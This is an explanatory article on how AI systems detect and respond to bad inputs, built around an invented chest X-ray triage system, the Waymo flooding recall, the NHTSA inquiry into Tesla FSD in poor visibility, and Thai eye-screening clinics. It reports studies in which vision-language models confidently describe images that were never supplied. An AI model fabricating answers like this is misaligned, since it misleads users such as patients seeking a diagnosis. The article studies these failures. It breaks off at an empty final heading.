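# How AI systems should handle degraded, ambiguous and unsupported inputs

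## What can be wrong with an input and how a system can respond

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in data, such as a photograph, a sensor reading or a typed question, and return an output, such as a label, a number, a passage of text or a steering command. Developers build and test these systems on certain kinds of input, but the systems also receive other kinds in use. Cameras fog up, staff mislabel files, and people phrase requests that could mean two things. Robustness is the ability to cope with such inputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* that AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse "or other adverse conditions".

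Most current systems are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples, called training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes down the rule that separates a healthy lung from a diseased one. According to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, the goal is a model that can respond to data absent from training. This works to the extent that the new data resemble the training data. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain.

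The running example is an invented hospital that takes about 240 chest X-rays a day. An AI system scores each film from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, including a collapsed lung, and moves the film to the top of the radiologists' queue if any score is above 50. The system supports only frontal chest films of adults. A radiologist signs every report.

### Five kinds of input problem

Suppose a patient coughs during an X-ray and the image comes out blurred. This is a degraded input because it is the right kind of image but some of its information is missing. Software cannot reliably restore the lost detail, but the patient is still in the room, so the radiographer can retake the X-ray.

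A malformed input breaks the rules of format, units or labelling that the software relies on, and a retake would be pointless. Some X-ray files, for example, store their grey values in reverse order, so bone comes out black. The information is all there, and a program can reverse the values without exposing the patient to more radiation. Hodge and colleagues mention a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 then looks plausible, but it means a warm day in Celsius and a frost in Fahrenheit.

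An ambiguous input has more than one reasonable reading. For example, a doctor might send a sharp, correctly formatted chest X-ray with the question "Normal?". Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiology has no agreed definition of the word. One study they cite excluded any chronic change or anatomical variation from "normal", while a doctor treating an elderly patient with long-standing lung disease may only want to know whether anything is new. The system has to ask which question the doctor meant, because image processing can't settle it.

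A clear X-ray of a knee is an unsupported input for the chest X-ray system. It falls outside the system's stated conditions of use, which vehicle engineers call the operational design domain. Neither retaking the image nor asking for clarification would make it suitable, so the system must reject it and someone must send it elsewhere.

Finally, an attacker may alter the pixels of a chest X-ray so that the system's tumour score drops while the image looks unchanged to a radiologist. Asking the sender for a better copy does not help with an adversarial input like this, because the sender may be the attacker. The hospital needs to isolate the file, fetch the original from the X-ray machine and find out how the altered copy got in.

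The categories overlap. A knee film labeled "chest" is both malformed and unsupported, and correcting the label would still leave it unsupported.

### Why a model returns an output anyway

A conventional program often halts on bad data with an error message. A neural network, the type of model behind most image and language systems, rarely does. A typical chest X-ray classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a raw score *x* for each finding. It then applies the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any *x* into a value between 0 and 1. A knee X-ray also gets a value for each finding, because no step in the calculation checks whether the image shows a chest.

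*A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) tested a chest X-ray classifier on X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. The classifier rejected none of them, and its scores separated chests from everything else no better than chance. Researchers call the cause the closed-world assumption. Every training image was a chest, so training never required the classifier to respond differently to anything else. Other classifiers divide 100% probability among a fixed list of classes, so some class always scores highest. *GIM* (2020) illustrates this with a network trained on three clusters of points, which assigns points from a fourth, unfamiliar cluster to one of the three with high confidence.

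Confidence here means a number the system attaches to an output to show how likely that output is to be correct. For instance, the hospital software in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and reports those above 50 as positive. Such a score matches the real chance of being correct only if the system is well calibrated.

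*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that the confidence of a very common family of networks can get arbitrarily close to 100% on inputs far enough from the training data. These networks are built from piecewise linear parts, so along a straight line leading away from the data, each class's raw score eventually changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing score pulls further and further ahead, and converting the scores to percentages turns that lead into near-certainty. A knee film is not extreme in this mathematical sense, so the theorem does not by itself explain the chest classifier's failure, but it does show that we cannot rely on these networks' confidence to fall with distance from the data. The paper also describes another type of network whose confidence is spread almost evenly over the classes far from the data.

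Models that produce text fail more persuasively. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. A user whose skin photograph fails to upload may therefore receive a diagnosis of melanoma instead of an error message. High benchmark scores do not rule out this problem. *Mirage* also reports that a small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat every leading image model and the radiologists' average on held-out questions.

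*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces models' unsupported answers to the training objective, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to the recorded answer. Under this objective, the best model that ignores the image scores worse than the best model that uses it by exactly *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*), the information the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. When the wording of the question gives most of the answer away, that penalty is close to zero. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never sees an example of declining. Fine-tuning a model on valid images alone made the problem worse, raising its rate of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images from 45% to 96%.

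Distribution shift can do similar damage even when no input looks odd. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. One classifier detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the original hospital and 0.8% at Stanford, or one of 121. It still ranked X-rays with oedema above those without it fairly well. The failure was in the cut-off score, which the researchers had set on data from the first hospital. A doctor at Stanford could not have noticed the problem from a single X-ray's result.

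### Six responses, from mildest to strongest

Since the model itself will nearly always produce something, the developers have to build the alternatives around it or train them in. The basic device is a flag, a signal that an input or output needs something other than normal handling. What follows the flag can be mild or drastic. For the chest system the options are these:

1. Proceed. The system scores the film and passes the result on.
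2. Proceed with limits. The film cuts off the base of the left lung, so the system reports on the visible part and marks the rest "not assessed".
3. Ask. The system sends the doctor a question about what "normal" should cover.
4. Abstain. The film is too blurred, and the system issues no findings and gives the reason.
5. Hand over. The system passes the case to a named member of staff, who takes the decision.
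6. Stop. After a machine update, forty films in a row arrive with reversed greys. The system shuts down and every film goes to the radiologists by the old route.

Researchers measuring how often a system answers usually also count asking and handing over as abstaining, because in each case the system withholds a definite answer. The responses are ordered by how far they depart from normal service, and a stronger response is not always safer. For example, an X-ray system that stops at night leaves urgent films waiting in date order, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

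### Four outcomes

An output is either right or wrong, and the system either flags it or does not, which gives four outcomes. A right, unflagged output is the normal case. Flagging a right output wastes someone's time, while flagging a wrong one gives someone a chance to catch the error. A wrong, unflagged output is a silent failure, and the people who use it have no reason to check it.

Reducing silent failures usually means more needless flags, because the evidence that an output is wrong is imperfect. Suppose the chest system computes a suspicion score for each film and flags every film above a threshold. Wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so lowering the threshold flags more of both. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 films, 60 of them with wrong outputs.

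| Outcome | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right, unflagged | 890 | 640 |
| Right, flagged | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong, flagged | 30 | 54 |
| Wrong, unflagged (silent failure) | 30 | 6 |

Catching 24 more errors adds 250 needless checks. A system that flagged every film would have no silent failures, but it wouldn't save anyone any work.

Real systems show the same trade-off between unsupported answers and needless refusals. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to decline when an image was blank or did not match the question. Averaged over four training runs, unsupported answers to blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, while needless refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. Most of the remaining unsupported answers involved wrong images of the right general type, such as another patient's scan, where the rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. They then made one of the trained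 models less likely to refuse by adjusting a single number. Its needless refusals fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, but its unsupported answers across all the unsuitable images rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

Systems that clear healthy chest films without a radiologist face the same choice. A diseased film that the system clears is a silent failure, and a healthy film that it sends to a radiologist is a needless flag. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from 11 studies. In a Danish study, the software wrongly cleared 10 of 1,100 abnormal films and needlessly flagged 309 of 429 normal ones. In a British study, it wrongly cleared 13 of 3,307 abnormal films and needlessly flagged 10 of 580 normal ones. The studies used different patients and software, so their results can't be compared directly, but a better signal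 can reduce both errors at once, while moving the threshold only trades one for the other.

### One bad scan from start to finish

A man who has fallen downstairs comes to the invented hospital for X-rays of his chest and left knee. The radiographer forgets to change the setting between exposures, so the machine labels both files "chest".

The knee film passes the first check, which is on the file, because its format is valid, its size is normal and its label names a supported body part. In many hospitals there would be no other check. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial chest X-ray system in Moscow's public hospitals and clinics. The system selected images by label and analysed 5,373 studies, but the researchers later excluded 621 of them, nearly 12%, because they showed side views, rotated patients or other parts of the body. Wrong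 labels are fairly common elsewhere too. In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, by Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025), two radiologists reviewed the body-part labels at two institutions and changed 3.9% at one and 12.8% at the other.

In the second check, a separate small model, trained on X-rays of the whole body, classifies the picture as a limb. That doesn't match the label, so the system raises a flag. Checks of this kind are good but not perfect. The one that Mitsuyama and colleagues built put 98.5% of films from an outside institution in the right category. If this check missed the knee, the film would go on to the chest model, and only a test for inputs unlike the training data could still catch it automatically.

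Here the check catches the wrong label. The system abstains, so no chest scores appear beside the film, and it sends the case to the radiographer with the note "labelled chest, appears to be a limb". She opens the film, corrects the label and sends it to the radiologist who reads bones. She also confirms that the man's real chest film went through, because a mislabelled file sometimes means that the right one is missing. This takes her two minutes. Without the second check, the chest model might have scored the knee 83 for a collapsed lung and put it at the top of the queue, ahead of a patient who actually had a collapsed lung.

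## Stating the conditions the system supports

The chest X-ray system could reject the knee film because its developers had written down that it was for frontal chest films of adults. Before software can act on that description, someone has to break it into attributes (body part, view, age), set a limit for each, and choose a measurement that shows whether a film is within the limit.

"Works in light rain" needs a measurable limit, which might hypothetically be 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, averaged over five minutes. If the rain sensor can be wrong by 0.5 millimetres an hour, the car should act at a reading of 2.0. The developers also have to decide what the car does when the sensor fails, since a missing reading doesn't mean the weather is dry. The robotaxi company Waymo (2022) described measuring weather with the same sensors its cars use for driving, and using the results to help define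 the conditions its cars support.

Other attributes require different sources of information. A vehicle's speed comes from wheel sensors, and its location comes from satellite positioning checked against a map. The X-ray machine's model and the patient's date of birth are fields in the image file. Small classifiers can estimate the language of a request or the type of a document, though language detection works much better on a page of text than on three words.

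A list of limits also needs a rule for the conditions it leaves out. If a car's list does not mention smoke, an engineer could treat smoke as allowed or as excluded. Excluding everything unlisted is safer, but then the developers have to list every harmless condition too.

### Cars, medical devices and language models

In SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving feature is designed to work, such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. A car's motorway feature and its parking feature can therefore have different ODDs. A level 4 car drives itself within its ODD, and if it cannot complete a trip, it must come to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, without a human's help. A level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a competent human driver could.

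ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). With a shared vocabulary, a regulator can compare two cars' ODDs line by line.

A medical device's intended use is a legal statement of what the device is for, usually including which patients it suits and who should operate it. Regulators judge the manufacturer's evidence against that statement. Unlike most ODD limits, an intended use can depend on what people do with the output. Suppose the chest system's intended use is to help radiologists decide which films to read first. If a hospital used the scores to send patients home without a radiologist's reading, it would be outside the intended use even with perfect films,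 and no check on the images could detect the misuse. Doctors in many countries can lawfully use a device outside its intended use, so the statement constrains the manufacturer more than the doctor.

Language model developers publish their models' limits in documents often called model cards or system cards. Some of these limits are easy to enforce. For example, software can count the length of a request exactly and reject one that is too long. Other limits are stated but not enforced. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, lists eight supported languages and puts use in others out of scope, but a user who writes to the model in Welsh will probably still get an answer. According to the card, the training data included more languages than these eight, so an unsupported input can be fairly similar to what a model was trained on.

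### Supported on paper, unfamiliar to the model

The opposite case is more dangerous, because a check against the written limits will miss it. Hodge and colleagues explain it with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. C, inside W, is the ODD, where the developers need to show that the system is safe. M, inside C, is the part of the ODD that the model has learned. M only approximates C, so some of C lies outside it, mainly because the developers could not collect enough data. M also contains gaps, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or the way the developers trained it.

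The developers have committed to making the system safe throughout C, but the model is dependable only in M \ B (M without the gaps).

Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside C, and nobody claimed the detector could read it. A rare European sign may fall in the grey area because it appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. Another European sign falls in B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the highest overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign. Both European signs are on roads the car supports, so a check on weather, speed and location would not flag either.

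More photographs should help with the rare sign. They may not help with the third, where the developers might have to change the model or the training settings. The developers could also shrink C by declaring a sign unsupported, but the car would then need to recognise that sign to avoid relying on its reading of it.

The X-ray system has the same problem. Roughly one person in 10,000 has organs in mirror-image positions, with the heart on the right. A frontal chest film of such an adult meets every written limit, yet a training set of 200,000 films would contain only about 20 like it. At 240 films a day, the hospital could expect about nine such films a year. The developers can write C down in advance but have to find the edges of M by testing.

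### Limits that are hard to sense, and limits that interact

A condition such as "no flooded roads" is very hard to measure. A camera can show water on the road, but not reliably how deep it is. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) notes that even water that looks shallow can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or fast currents. Developers therefore often measure a proxy, something easier to observe that usually accompanies the condition they care about. A flood warning is a proxy for water on the road. Age is a proxy too. The X-ray system's limit of 18 years stands in for chest anatomy, which doesn't change abruptly at that age. A proxy fails when it doesn't match the real condition, as when a burst water main floods a street and no flood warning is in effect.

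Limits can also interact. Suppose an invented car supports speeds up to 65 mph, wet roads, and visibility down to 100 metres. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the half-second before the brakes act, *μ* is the grip between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 65 mph (29 metres per second) on a dry road with *μ* = 0.7, the car stops in 76 metres, so it can stop within the distance it can see. On a wet road with *μ* = 0.4 it needs 122 metres, which is fine on a clear day. In rain and fog together, the car meets all three limits and still cannot stop in time for an obstacle that appears at 100 metres. The engineers need a rule that ties speed to grip and visibility, which in this case would slow the car to about 58 mph.

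Nobody can test every combination. Ten conditions with three levels each already make 59,049 of them.

### Conditions for the X-ray system

The table gives some of the invented hospital's limits.

| Limit | How the system measures it | What happens when a film exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, frontal view | File label, plus a separate model that classifies the picture | No scores; the film goes back to the radiographer |
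| Patient aged 18 or over | Date of birth and date of X-ray in the file | No scores; the film joins the ordinary queue. A missing date counts as under 18 |
| One of five tested X-ray machines | Model and software version in the file | No scores until staff have checked 200 films from the new machine or version |
| At least 95% of each lung in the picture | A model that outlines the lungs and estimates what is missing | Scores for the visible part; the rest marked "not assessed" |
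| Sharp enough to read | A blur score, with a cut-off based on radiologists' judgements | No scores; the radiographer considers a retake |
| No lung previously removed | A search of the referral and old reports | Scores appear with a warning |

The first row needs two measurements because labels are often wrong, as the Moscow trial showed. The last row is the weakest because the search finds nothing if the operation took place abroad and the referral does not mention it. The system then treats a film with half the chest empty as an ordinary one.

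Each limit also makes the system somewhat less useful. Ten limits that each admit 97% of films would together admit about 74% if they were independent, and 70% at worst. Which films they exclude also matters. Films taken at the bedside with a portable machine tend to be worse, so excluding them would probably reduce the system's error rate. But hospitals take bedside films of patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, and if those films were excluded, the system could not help move a patient with a collapsed lung to the top of the queue.

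### The Waymo flooding recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) notes that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in the city earlier that month. According to Government Technology, cars with passengers had also got stuck in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September.

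Waymo describes the defect in one sentence of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to the form, on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The defect thus depends on both flooding and road speed. The form's space for describing the cause is blank.

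The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owned every car and did not need to bring any of them to a garage. On the day of the accident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall, Waymo narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation to exclude conditions in which they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. In the diagram's terms, this interim remedy made C smaller. As the form describes it, the remedy did not change what a car would do if it still reached floodwater.

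That happened a month later, on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour and an empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded road. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that this was before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before any of Waymo's other internal triggers had taken effect. The new limit depended on a proxy for flooding, which had not yet changed when the road flooded.

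Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), was riding in another Waymo car in the city that day. It got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute trip. First it tried to pull over into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. Then it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while other cars were getting through in the shallower one. One passenger's account can't show how often this happened, but it suggests that late warnings weren't the only problem, because the car also failed to detect or avoid water directly ahead. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a broken water main.

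By 21 May Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April. AccuWeather's count of six cities also includes Nashville. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said a pause was right in the short term, but in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". Smith expected Waymo to need more training, simulation and data, probably including a lot of supervised driving. Floods are difficult to prepare for this way because they are rare and dangerous to drive through.

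Service resumed in Atlanta after about a week, but in San Antonio only in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists two changes: alerts that respond faster to heavy rain, and software that better detects and avoids floodwater. The second change matters more because it addresses the cars' own ability to handle water as well as the limits on where they go.

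The next big test came in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on the city centre, nearly the average for the whole month. This time Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it suspended service at about 11 a.m., according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor said that at least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before Waymo staff remotely moved the car to the right-hand lane.

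At least one car failed differently from the one in April. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers. It stayed out of the flood but held up other traffic by blocking one of the few passable lanes.

Waymo then began to pause service across whole areas before storms. It stopped service in the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). On 1 December it parked its cars in Los Angeles. A limit that covers a whole city is much easier to apply than one that depends on the depth of water in a lane, but it also rules out many dry roads when some people urgently need transport. During the Los Angeles storm, Uber offered free rides to and from emergency shelters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm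 pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have filed a final remedy for the flooding recall. It said in its original report that it was developing one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (NHTSA, 2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. The software changes that preceded the return to San Antonio may be part of that remedy, but no amended report saying so appears to be public. Waymo does describe specific software changes in its report on a separate recall over construction zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026).

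## Checking inputs before the model uses them

The limits in the X-ray table protect patients only if software checks each film against them before the model computes a score. Programmers call this input validation. They usually run the quick, exact checks first, because software can't measure the blur of a file that won't open.

### From file format to content

A format check confirms that a file opens, has the expected type and size, and contains every required field. It catches an X-ray that lost its last rows of pixels when the network dropped. It would also have caught the missing images that Asadi and colleagues' models described in detail, because a program can count attachments. It misses placeholders, such as the 1 January 1900 that a busy clerk may type when the booking software refuses a blank date of birth.

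A range check catches that one, because it would make the patient 126 years old. But limits wide enough for every real patient also let many mistakes through. If a nurse enters a 70-kilogram woman's weight in pounds, the kilogram field will read 154, which is unusual but possible. Software that calculates a drug dose from weight would then recommend 2.2 times the correct dose. Comparing the entry with her last recorded weight would reveal the error.

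Data can also be correct but old. A reading's age is the time since it was measured, and the acceptable age depends on how fast the quantity changes. A year-old measurement of an adult's height can be acceptable, while a car at 65 mph moves 2.9 metres in a tenth of a second. An age check catches a blood pressure reading from yesterday on today's chart. It misses a frozen camera if the software stamps each image with its arrival time, because each copy of the same picture gets a new time. Comparing successive images helps detect the freeze, since electronic noise means that two real photographs are almost never identical.

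If two sensors measure the same quantity with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, software can flag any pair of readings that differ by more than 3√(σ₁² + σ₂²). For two speed sensors that are each typically wrong by 0.5 metres a second, the limit is about 2.1 metres a second. When a car's wheels spin on ice, the wheel sensors give a much higher speed than satellite positioning does, so the software flags the readings. With only two sensors, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. The check also misses any fault that affects both in the same way, such as when two cameras face a low sun and neither detects the lorry ahead.

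Quality checks estimate how much detail an input has kept. To detect blur, software commonly measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, because blurring smooths out edges. This catches an X-ray blurred by a patient's cough. But one score for a whole image can hide damage to the part that matters. A raindrop on a car's camera lens might cover only 1% of the picture but completely hide a distant pedestrian. Quality checks can also reject some groups more often than others. For example, a cataract clouds photographs of the retina, so a strict check on eye photographs rejects people who already have an eye disease.

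The content check tests whether the input is the right kind of thing, and it stopped the knee film. For a referral letter, software can identify the language and compare the number of pages with a footer such as "page 2 of 3". The page comparison catches a letter whose last page was left in the scanner, but not a complete letter about the wrong patient. A content classifier can recognize only the kinds of content in its training data, but statistical novelty scores can help detect some other kinds.

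### Reject, repair, ask again or pass on

Repairing an input is the best response when the correction is certain, as when a file's header states that its grey values are reversed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, applies a similar test to cars by limiting "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. Wipers may clear rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and a camera can adjust its exposure in bright light.

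A repair that involves guessing is more dangerous than one that doesn't, because the repaired input then passes every later check. Software that sharpens a blurred chest X-ray can add crisp edges where the original contained no information. The system should therefore keep the original and record what it changed.

Asking for a new input is easy while the source is still available. A phone app, for example, can alert its user immediately that a photograph is too dark, but a hospital patient who has gone home would have to travel back. The message also has to name the fault, because users can't tell from "poor quality" what to change.

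If a defect spoils only part of the output, as when a chest X-ray cuts off the base of one lung, the system can flag the input and pass it on to the model. The flag helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. The system should reject inputs that cannot give a useful output, but it still needs somewhere to send them.

The right response depends on the situation as well as the defect. If a blurred chest X-ray is of an outpatient with a mild cough, the radiographer should retake it. If it is of an unconscious patient whose lung may have collapsed, a radiologist should look at it immediately while the radiographer takes another.

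### How filling in a value hides that it was missing

Developers are tempted to fill in missing values because most models need a number in every position. Suppose a hospital ward system reads each patient's blood oxygen every minute. At 2 a.m. a finger sensor slips off a patient whose last reading was 97%, and the software repeats that value. Over the next 40 minutes the patient's real level falls to 84%, which is dangerous, but the model still receives 97%. The repeated value passes the format and range checks, and it also passes the age check if the software gives each copy a new timestamp. If the software had left the field empty, a nurse would have known to check the sensor.

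To prevent this, the system can store with each value whether it is a real measurement and when the last real measurement took place. It can then stop repeating a value after, say, three minutes.

Filling gaps with an average causes a different problem. Suppose doctors order a lactate test, which helps identify shock, for 200 of 1,000 patients, mostly the ones who look ill. Their results average 3.0, while a healthy result is about 1.0. If the software fills in 3.0 for the other 800 patients, they will all look sick, though most are healthy.

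Developers often add an extra input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present. A model trained on a hospital's records will probably learn that a missing lactate result means a lower risk, because doctors don't test patients who look well. This works until the laboratory's computer fails and results go missing for the sickest patients too. The model then lowers their risk scores.

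A more cautious method is to run the model several times with different plausible values, as statisticians do formally in multiple imputation. If the ward system calculates a 4% risk of collapse at an oxygen level of 97% and a 55% risk at 84%, the missing reading matters and a nurse should refit the sensor. If the risk hardly changes, the system can continue and mark its output as based on incomplete data.

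### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust have impaired the cameras and warn the driver. This is a signal-quality check that passes the problem to a person.

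NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It completed the first stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), having identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury. In the fatal crash, in November 2023, a 2021 Model Y struck a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained more crashes of this type, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

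Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It would probably not have changed the other six. In its document opening the next stage, also dated 18 March, NHTSA raises concerns about the detector both as first released and as later updated.

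The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because a warning that works produces no crash report. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

Radar can work through glare and fog, so it could have given the software something to compare with the cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that ordinary radar made the combined signal noisier and the cars less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Musk conceded in private messages to the site's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed, which the editor disputed. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers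 from the title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss, but the document is not public. There is also no public evidence on whether radar would have prevented these nine crashes.

#### A correct warning can still come too late

The stopping-distance formula for the invented car can show how much the timing of a check matters. The car now has to detect the problem and alert the driver, who has to react, before the brakes act:

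*d* = *v*(*t*_detect + *t*_alert + *t*_react) + *v*²/(2*μg*)

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph on a dry road when dust blinds its camera, 200 metres from a stopped lorry. The detector takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the problem, the alert takes half a second, and the driver brakes 2 seconds later, which is quick for someone who has not been steering. The car stops in 177 metres. If the detector takes 3 seconds instead, the car needs 221 metres to stop and hits the lorry at about 38 mph. The detector correctly identifies the problem in both cases, so a test that counted only correct detections would give it a perfect score despite the delay.

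A detector is often slow because it waits for several bad images in a row, which increases *t*_detect but avoids raising an alarm at every passing shadow. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any trade-offs. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and then disengage. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert that the driver doesn't notice increases *t*_react.

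The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage after which NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall. It covers about 3.2 million cars and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis. As of early December 2026, no recall or other outcome appears to be public.

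### What strict checks cost in Thai eye clinics

By contrast, the input check in Google's eye-screening system in Thailand rejected too many photographs. The system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use in 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

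Before clinics began using Google's system, nurses emailed batches of normal-looking photographs to a specialist, and results typically came back within one to two weeks. The system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, but Google had designed it to reject any photograph below a set quality to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and were most frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease.

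The check may well have prevented some wrong results. The larger fault was that patients had to travel when their photographs were rejected. Under the old procedure, a specialist would at least have looked at the photographs, and the clinics could have kept sending rejected images to specialists. Google's researchers were considering training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, and also thought the model could learn to handle imperfect images better.

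Laboratory results had given little warning of this. An earlier Thai evaluation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), analysed 25,326 images, all gradable (clear enough to assess). Accuracy on such a set does not account for photographs that a quality check would reject. If a system accepts 80% of images and is right about 90% of those, it gives a correct result for 72% of all images. The share of patients affected can be higher than the share of images rejected, because screening normally covers both eyes. If each eye's photograph had a 20% chance of rejection, independently of the other, 36% of patients would have at least one rejected.

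These events are more than six years old, and the rejection rate comes from one early system, but a developer today would still need to measure the rate with the clinic's own cameras, lighting and staff.

### Speech recognition during silence

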